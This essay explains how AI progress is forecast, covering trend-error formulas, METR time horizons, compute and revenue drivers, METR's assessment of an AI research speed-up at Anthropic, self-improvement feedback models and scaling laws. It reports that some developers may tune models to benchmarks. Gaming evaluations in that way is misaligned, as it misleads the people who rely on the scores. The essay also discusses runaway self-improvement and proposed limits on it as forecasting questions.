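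Hard disk costs later ended up outside even these wide ranges. From 2012 to 2025, they fell by only 13% a year, or fourfold in ten years. With these figures, the formula would in 2012 have given a fall that small a chance of less than 1%, even after allowing for autocorrelation. A single miss does not refute a method that Farmer and Lafond tested on 53 technologies. But a formula based on past volatility cannot represent the physical limits that slowed disks, because they were not a random shock of the usual size.

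Autocorrelation can greatly change the estimated chance of unlikely outcomes. Starting from the 2013 price, Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar panels would continue to get about 10% cheaper each year, with a 5% chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without autocorrelation, their formula would have given a chance of about 1%.

### Uncertain levels and uncertain dates

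An error in a forecast can also be measured in years, by dividing the error in the logarithm by the yearly drift. When a trend is steep compared with its volatility, even a large error in the level means only a small error in the date. A typical yearly shock raises the cost of hard disks by 38%, but the usual decline makes up for that in under seven months. A typical shock raises the cost of solar panels by only 16%, but making up for it takes a year and a half because their costs fall much more slowly.

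The AI time horizon shows the same effect when only the growth rate is uncertain. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 107 days | 113-fold | 1.9 years |
| 131 days | 48-fold | 2.4 years |
| 161 days | 23-fold | 2.9 years |

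The level is uncertain by a factor of almost five after two years and 24 after four. The date of a 100-fold rise is uncertain by one year. For any target, the longest estimate of the time needed to reach it is 1.5 times the shortest.

Uncertainty about today's level matters even less for the date. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. That is just over two doublings, or about nine months of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that even if every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast dates would move by only about two years at the seven-month doubling time METR was using.

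Forecasters can therefore often predict when AI will reach a threshold precisely enough to be useful, even when they can't do the same for the level it will reach by a given date. For example, a company that wants to know when AI might handle tasks 100 times as long as today's can plan around a one-year window. But the same trend gives too wide a range for most purposes for the length of tasks AI will handle in two years.

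This advantage depends on knowing the growth rate fairly well. When METR fitted only data from 2024 and 2025, its forecast date for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier, a bigger change than a tenfold measurement error would cause. METR was fairly confident only that the horizon was doubling between one and four times a year. At those rates, a 100-fold rise could take anywhere from 1.7 to 6.6 years.

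Dates also become very uncertain if growth may slow down or speed up. If disk costs fall 13% a year, the 330-fold fall that the formula predicted for ten years would take about 42 years. If growth levels off below the threshold, it will never reach it. For growth that speeds up, METR (2026) pointed out that changing how quickly doubling times shrink can move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

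### What the formula omits for AI

Farmer and Lafond's sample contains no AI systems, so anyone who applies the formula to AI assumes that AI behaves like the technologies in the sample. DNA sequencing improved the fastest of those technologies, but a time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows more than twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. INET Oxford, the research institute where they developed the method, plans to extend this line of work to how quickly AI tools spread and improve.

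The AI record is also very short. The period from 2023 to 2026 has only three yearly changes, so few that the formula gives an infinite expected squared error. Starting in 2019 gives about six. With the same volatility, a five-year forecast based on six changes has a range about 1.5 times as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as one based on the 19 changes available for hard disks.

Testing more models each year would not solve this problem. In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. Extra models help to estimate the volatility, but only data covering a longer period can make the estimate of the long-run rate more precise. A series of record-breaking models also differs from a series of costs because it includes a new model only if that model beats the previous best. The series can stay flat but never fall, so it may make progress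 look steadier than it is.

Measurement error is another difficulty, because a time horizon is a statistical estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian stress. Farmer and Lafond's method starts from the latest value, so any error in that value carries through the whole forecast. For AI, it may be safer to start from the average time horizon of several recent models or from the fitted line, even though starting from the latest value worked better for technology costs.

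Some measurement errors also change the slope. In METR's revised task set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest had estimated times. METR acknowledged that if those estimates were consistently too long or too short, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Such an error would affect the newest models most, and the error formula has no term for it.

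Changing the tasks can have a similar effect. METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, just outside the 95% interval from the new ones. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and test runs, so it reflects uncertainty about which tasks the set happened to include, but not the choice of starting date or the possibility that growth will change. Farmer and Lafond faced a milder version of the problem of changing tasks, since a television in one decade is not the same product as a television in the next. They expected that better data with constant units would make forecasts more accurate.

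Published AI forecasts can leave out future shocks in the same way. Ho and colleagues extended their index to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is more than eleven times the bottom, but the uncertainty in their yearly gain, from 0.45 to 0.67 index units, is enough by itself to produce an elevenfold spread over three years. The interval therefore has little room for future shocks, and Ho and colleagues warned that their method does not account for what drives the trend.

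Breaks in the trend are the hardest omission to correct. A shortage of electricity or money could stop the growth of training compute within a year or two, and AI systems that took over most AI research could speed progress up sharply. Either change might be larger than any in Farmer and Lafond's sample, so a forecaster can't use their 53 technologies to estimate how likely it is. A forecaster can instead treat the formula's range as the minimum uncertainty, which assumes the trend continues, and separately estimate the chance of a break using evidence about its causes.

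## Finding what drives the trend and how long it can last

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a trend will break either by looking only at how long it has lasted or by working out what causes the growth and how long each cause can continue.

### Judging a trend by its age

A common reply to forecasts of rapid AI progress is that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. Scott Alexander accepted this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), but pointed out that it doesn't tell us when the curve will bend. He collected forecasts that had trends bending too early. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling, and the World Energy Outlook kept predicting that solar installations would stop growing. His top example was the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data.

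Alexander also described a trend that stopped. The air speed record rose to about 3,500 kilometres an hour through three or four generations of engine, each replacing one that had reached its limits. After that, nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. He picked his examples to make a point, and Kryder's disk forecast went wrong in the opposite direction, so these examples do not show which mistake is more common.

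Alexander recommended Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes. Under this rule, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dated the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, and calculated a 22% chance that it would end within the next two years.

The figure follows from one assumption. Let *a* be the trend's age and *T* its total lifetime. If we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, the fraction already past, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least *t* more years only if that fraction is no more than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Therefore

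chance of ending within *t* years = 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*).

With *a* = 7 and *t* = 2, this is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The chance of ending within seven years is half, so seven years is the median, though Alexander also called it the average. The average is infinite because the formula gives extremely long lifetimes enough probability to make it so. If we instead choose a distribution from the same family with an average of seven more years, the chance of lasting *t* years becomes (*a*/(*a* + *t*))². The trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median remaining lifetime of less than three years.

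The starting date matters even more. The table uses the original formula and approximate ages in late 2026.

| Trend dated from | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, start of the deep learning boom | 14 | 13% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% |
| April 2024, bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index | 2.5 | 44% |
| October 2025, speed-up at Anthropic | 1 | 67% |

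Which row to use depends on the question. If we want to know whether AI will keep improving quickly at all, 2019 is a reasonable start date, because a change of pace in 2024 doesn't end that trend. If we extrapolate the pace of the past year, the trend starts in October 2025, and there is about a two-thirds chance that the pace will change within two years. It could speed up again, since Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of the change.

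The rule's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people ask how long a trend will last once it has become noticeable. Still, the rule would have helped with hard disks. By 2005 their fast growth had lasted 15 years, so the rule gave a 25% chance that it would end within the next five, a risk that Kryder's extrapolation left out.

Alexander offered Lindy's law as a default, but wrote that it is better to understand the process behind a trend. Someone who can forecast chip supply or the cost of the next data centre should adjust the 22% accordingly.

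### Separating computing from better methods

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a training method gets out of each operation. Their yearly growth factors multiply too, so we can calculate how fast effective compute would grow if one of them stopped growing.

Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods bring a gain of about sixfold a year, while the research Suleyman cites, in which the compute needed halves every eight months, implies 2.8-fold. Chip sales are only a rough stand-in for the compute used in a single training run, so the following figures are illustrative.

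| Scenario | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 2.5-fold, methods sixfold | 15-fold | 3.1 months |
| Chips 2.5-fold, methods 2.8-fold | 7-fold | 4.3 months |
| Chips stop growing, methods sixfold | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Chips 2.5-fold, methods stop improving | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

On these numbers, losing either source of growth would slow progress without ending it. That is too optimistic if the two depend on each other, as they probably do. Researchers test new methods by running experiments, so a chip shortage would also slow the development of new methods.

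### A compute trend that slowed

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used for the largest well-known AI results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI later added an estimate that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012.

OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips, and physics to limit each chip's efficiency, but thought the trend could continue for several more years.

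The figures in "AI and Compute" suggest when the trend would have become unaffordable. The largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. The computing used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. If chips delivered 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, the hardware cost of the largest run would still grow about eightfold a year. Starting from $5 million, it would reach $1 trillion in just under six years. Readers could therefore have calculated in 2018 that the trend had to slow down by about 2024.

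Growth in training compute did slow down. By OpenAI's figures, training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Eight more years at the same pace would have led to about 5 × 10^31, whereas Suleyman gives over 10^26 for the largest models of 2025. The extrapolation was therefore too high by a factor on the order of 100,000. After 2017 the doubling time was about ten months, or somewhat less if the largest runs were well above 10^26. AlphaGo Zero was also unusually large for its time, which made the original trend line too steep.

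The same figures show that Suleyman's average of one doubling every four and a half months overstates the recent pace, because it combines very fast growth before 2018 with much slower growth afterwards.

### Chips, money, electricity and data

AI chip sales show a similar slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that they are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That is still fast, but a forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for three years would have predicted 216-fold growth, compared with about 16-fold at the later rate.

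Chip purchases ultimately depend on what customers and investors will pay. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent faster-than-exponential growth comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Its revenue was growing tenfold a year, while OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold. If the rates stayed at 10 and 3.5, the two companies' combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold a year when Anthropic had a tenth of it and 6.8-fold when Anthropic had half, though neither company had sped up.

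Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing at the same rate once it had most of the revenue. It cannot do so for long. A company with $100 billion in yearly revenue that grew tenfold each year would reach $100 trillion in three years, which is nearly the output of the world economy. Revenue growth must slow well before then, and spending on chips can exceed revenue only as long as investors cover the difference.

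Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, the electricity needed by each year's new chips grows about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the equivalent of Colossus 2 four years later would need about 13,000 megawatts. Developers can spread the work over several sites, so a power shortage would probably cause a series of delays rather than a sudden stop.

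Data is the least certain of these limits. The supply of human writing grows slowly, and developers have already used much of what is freely available. Alexander noted that researchers keep inventing ways to generate new data, and that forecasters do not know how long this can continue. For example, developers can train a model on problems whose answers a program can check. This suits mathematics and coding better than work where quality depends on judgement.

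### Progress with less compute than outsiders assumed

Outsiders have often had to guess how much compute a model used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in abilities in recent years.

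Suleyman infers growing ability from growing training compute. If a company can set records with less compute than the previous year's largest models used, ability depends less closely on compute than his curve suggests. A forecaster who overestimated the compute used for the record-setting models would also have credited compute for improvements that came from better methods.

This means a limit on training compute threatens the trend less, but the trend is also harder to judge from outside, because new methods stay secret while analysts can count chips and photograph building sites. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it for experiments even when the final training run is modest.

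Pretraining loss, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both published, helps to separate the causes of the trend. It measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. The loss fell over time at both companies. Kaplan noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. If test scores rise much faster than the loss falls, the extra improvement probably comes from that later stage.

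### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Even if all of these inputs grow steadily, progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

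METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for unreleased models.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
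| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their improvement since then. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse by comparison. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, so the newest scores are the least reliable.

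METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. AI systems were not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) added that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

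Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that most of the evidence behind the main conclusions was removed to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

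Doubling is also a formal threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one indicator in the private version was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early November Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.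 Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

The speed-up is fairly well supported, but its cause is debatable. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a discussion thread that later covered METR's report, compared Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may simply have made the same training improvement a year later.

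This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers. If it is right, the speed-up would be a single step, and progress at Anthropic would stay at the new rate or fall back, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising the rate. One year of data can hardly distinguish the two explanations. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger type of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted quite well. A larger model gives that kind of jump once, and another jump requires another increase in size.

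Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepted that AI had made researchers more productive but argued that this would have led Anthropic to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli used a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, doubling compute alone by 37%, and doubling both by 100%. If labour and compute grew at the same rate, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also put the share due to AI below half.

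Whether to credit AI with the extra compute is partly a matter of definition, since the company would have had less reason to buy it if AI hadn't made its researchers faster. But the distinction between extra compute and faster researchers matters for a forecast, because if research needs both, a shortage of chips can stop the feedback loop.

### From a doubling to a runaway process

Cotra argued that a twofold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. The calculation has three steps.

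1. **From overall progress to methods.** Training compute was not growing any faster, so better methods must have provided all of the acceleration. Suppose compute used to supply a third of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, and methods two thirds. To double the total, methods must go from 2/3 to 5/3, which is 2.5 times as fast. If each used to supply half, methods must go three times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.
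2. **From methods to labour.** Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **Allowing for harder problems.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months therefore needs more labour than reaching it did, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

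Staff at Anthropic informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold. This is consistent with Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the model is flexible enough to produce a 4-fold speed-up as easily as a 10-fold one.

Cotra then let the process compound, with better AI speeding up the researchers who improve it further. A naive extrapolation of this led to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, within a year.

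A simpler model shows that such a result depends on how much progress each doubling of speed needs. In the past year, Anthropic made about as much progress as it used to make in two years. Suppose that making the same amount of progress again would double its speed again. At the current speed, this takes one year. If each later doubling needs the same amount of progress, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 years, after which the speed is infinite. But each doubling may need more progress than the last.

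| Progress needed for each doubling of speed | Time each doubling takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 1, 0.5, 0.25 years ... | infinite speed after 2 years |
| 1.5 times the last | 1, 0.75, 0.56 years ... | infinite speed after 4 years |
| 2 times the last | 1, 1, 1 years ... | speed doubles every year |
| 3 times the last | 1, 1.5, 2.25 years ... | speed keeps rising, but ever more slowly |

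Nobody has measured the number in the first column. Measuring it requires at least two doublings, so that we can see whether the second was harder than the first. Infinite speed is impossible, so the upper rows can describe only the period before some other limit applies.

### The case for bottlenecks

The most likely such limit is computing power for experiments. Cotra's second step assumes that extra labour always helps, though by less and less. Amdahl's law, applied to researchers instead of processor cores, suggests a different formula, in which the speedup has a limit. If a third of research time is spent waiting for experiments that faster researchers cannot shorten, research can never go more than three times as fast.

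| Speed of researchers' own work | Progress in methods, Cotra's formula | Progress in methods, one third fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.9 times |

Both formulas fit METR's observations. They differ only when researchers work far faster than they do now, and then one leads to continuing acceleration and the other to almost none. A forecast depends more on which formula is used than on whether the current speed-up is a factor of 1.5 or 2.

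Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated two conclusions that people had drawn from METR's findings. The first is that AI will soon be able to do all AI research by itself. Davidson considered the evidence for this strong, because AI is closer to that point, and approaching it faster, than he had believed. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, and he became only moderately more confident of this.

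The second conclusion depends on a feedback loop with three links, each of which must be strong enough. Higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index must produce more research labour, more labour must add to total research effort even when compute does not grow, and more effort must produce higher scores. Davidson thought the evidence had considerably strengthened the case for the first link and slightly strengthened the case for the third. On the second link, METR's results count against the view that compute limits research as soon as labour grows faster than compute, but they don't rule out a limit that appears later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, so researchers would not discover them without larger training runs.

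Davidson wrote that compute growth had not accelerated, whereas Tadepalli's argument requires more compute for experiments. If Davidson is right, researchers have already doubled progress without faster compute growth, which is good evidence against an early bottleneck. But if Tadepalli is right, they may have avoided the bottleneck only by using more compute. Public data on how Anthropic divides its compute could help settle who is right.

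Davidson expected full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even without a runaway loop. So a forecaster who rejects an intelligence explosion still has good reason not to extend the current trend line unchanged.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

The AI Futures Project used METR's report to revise its forecasts five days later. Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They focused on when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which is roughly when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

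| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Continuing the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in Anthropic's share of automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Continuing the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

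All the authors thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

The dates in the table are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several use Anthropic's reports about its own work, and others use METR's estimate. If AI's share of the speed-up is below half, most of the dates would move later. Only the full model allows automation to change the rate of progress over time. The rest extend recent trends, so their dates could be too late if the loop is strong.

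The February date needs particular caution. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which that speed-up happened, so the new median comes from futures they had considered very unlikely. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later. They described their search for the model's mistake as highly preliminary.

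These methods have an advantage over the ones they replaced, because measuring how much AI speeds up research comes closer to the cause that the forecast depends on. The group's earlier model relied on METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

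### Signs that a driver is failing or strengthening

Changes in some drivers are easier to foresee than changes in others. Chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, so analysts can often see a shortage coming. A new training method may arrive with no public notice. The next table lists signs to look for.

| Driver | Signs of weakening | Signs of strengthening |
|---|---|---|
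| Chips | Sales take longer than nine months to double | Doubling time falls back towards its 2023 level |
| Money | Growth slows at each large company, or investors stop covering losses | Revenue keeps pace with spending on chips |
| Electricity | Finished chips wait for power | New sites open on schedule |
| Data | Gains appear only where programs can check the answers | Gains spread to work that needs judgement |
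| Methods | Pretraining loss and test scores both level off while compute grows | Smaller training runs match last year's best models |
| AI in research | Researchers report larger speed-ups but models improve no faster | The rate of improvement rises again with no extra compute |

Totals across companies can mislead, as the revenue figures show, so growth should be checked one company at a time. The last row is the most useful for judging a feedback loop. If AI is doing more of the research each quarter and progress has stopped accelerating, something other than labour is now limiting progress.

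Much of this evidence exists only inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute figures would bear directly on the disagreement between Tadepalli and Davidson. But Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic stopped a planned check of how it split compute between safety and other research, so METR reached no conclusion about the split.

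Forecasters can also combine estimates for separate drivers. If five independent drivers each have a 5% chance of failing within two years, there is a 23% chance that at least one will fail, which happens to be close to Alexander's figure. In practice, the drivers would tend to fail together. If investors lost confidence, companies would buy fewer chips, cancel power contracts and run fewer experiments. For the same average risk per driver, this makes it less likely that any driver fails, but a failure would be much worse because others would tend to fail with it.

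A deliberate slowdown would not show up in any of the physical drivers beforehand. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits for measures such as pretraining loss and not pass them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit on AI self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 assume no such slowdown, so anyone who uses them has to estimate the chance of one separately.

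## Predicting which abilities will appear

A forecaster who correctly judges the causes of a trend still has to work out which abilities it will produce. They may expect training compute to grow tenfold, or the best models to gain ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and still not know whether the next model will be able to prepare a company's tax return. Researchers can forecast a language model's average error very accurately, but their forecasts for single tasks are much less reliable. For an ability that no model has yet shown, they have no trend to extend.

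### Scaling laws

A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 13.5%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

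*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* · *C*^−*α*

Here *C* is training compute, and *A* and *α* are positive constants. *L*∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Multiplying compute by *k* multiplies the loss above this floor by *k*^−*α*, whatever the starting point.

The exponent *α* is usually small for language models. With *α* = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

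| Compute multiplied by | Excess loss remaining |
|---|---|
| 2 | 97% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the remaining excess, so halving the excess takes about a million times as much compute. If compute grows by the same percentage every year, the excess falls by a constant but much smaller percentage each year.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and that details such as the number of layers in a model hardly mattered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the trends' exponents as 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. Doubling a model's size therefore lowers its loss by about 5%, and doubling its data lowers it by about 6%, as long as nothing else limits performance.

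In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between the two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, gives the team's formula as

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the floor. The team concluded that developers should increase size and data at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Most large models of the time had far too little data for their size. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended larger models partly because they extrapolated from early stages of training. Their curves had looked very regular, but they described one way of training models, and a better way gave a lower loss for the same compute.

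### How a smooth total can contain sudden changes

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, noted that the loss can fall smoothly while particular skills appear abruptly. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on one day. Any single task makes up a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so a large change in performance on that task barely affects the overall loss.

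Suppose a model has 1,000 skills to learn, and it learns each one abruptly, which lowers the total loss by 0.001. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 100 skills, the loss falls by 0.1 each time, and the drop from any single skill is too small to see on a graph of loss against compute. Extending the line would correctly predict about 100 new skills from the next tenfold increase, but not which ones.

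Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples from existing models:

- Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%.
- DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. The version with 280 billion scored 60%.
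- Google's program-writing models went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size doubled, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase.

An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody has tried to use it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic. Even the developer may not know what an existing model can do, which makes it harder to predict what its successor will be able to do.

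### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of a scaling law. OpenAI fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to results from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run, and it was very accurate.

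OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's ability to write code. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute, so it could predict GPT-4's performance by extending the curve from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Before training finished, it recorded predictions for six groups of problems, sorted by difficulty. OpenAI published the result for the third-easiest group, where its prediction was very accurate. Four of the other five predictions were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

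OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because it could not estimate very low pass rates, and it fitted the curve only to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore succeeded in predicting how much an existing ability would improve, but it did not test whether OpenAI could foresee a new one.

Hindsight Neglect is a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. The model must judge whether a bet was a sensible decision after reading about an outcome that suggests the wrong answer, such as a loss on a bet with very good odds. Among earlier models, accuracy fell as size increased, but GPT-4 did much better than they had, so extending the downward trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict.

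### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to chance until the models reach some scale, then rises well above chance. They listed dozens of examples and concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

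A flat trend line can mislead experts, as it did with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing in the main version of the test. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested training one that reads text in both directions. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10^23 operations, also failed. Then Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, beat guessing after training with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about five times as many as Chinchilla.

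Wei and colleagues thought the same ability could appear at different scales, since better data or training methods can bring it to smaller models. In one study, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks. But another team soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design.

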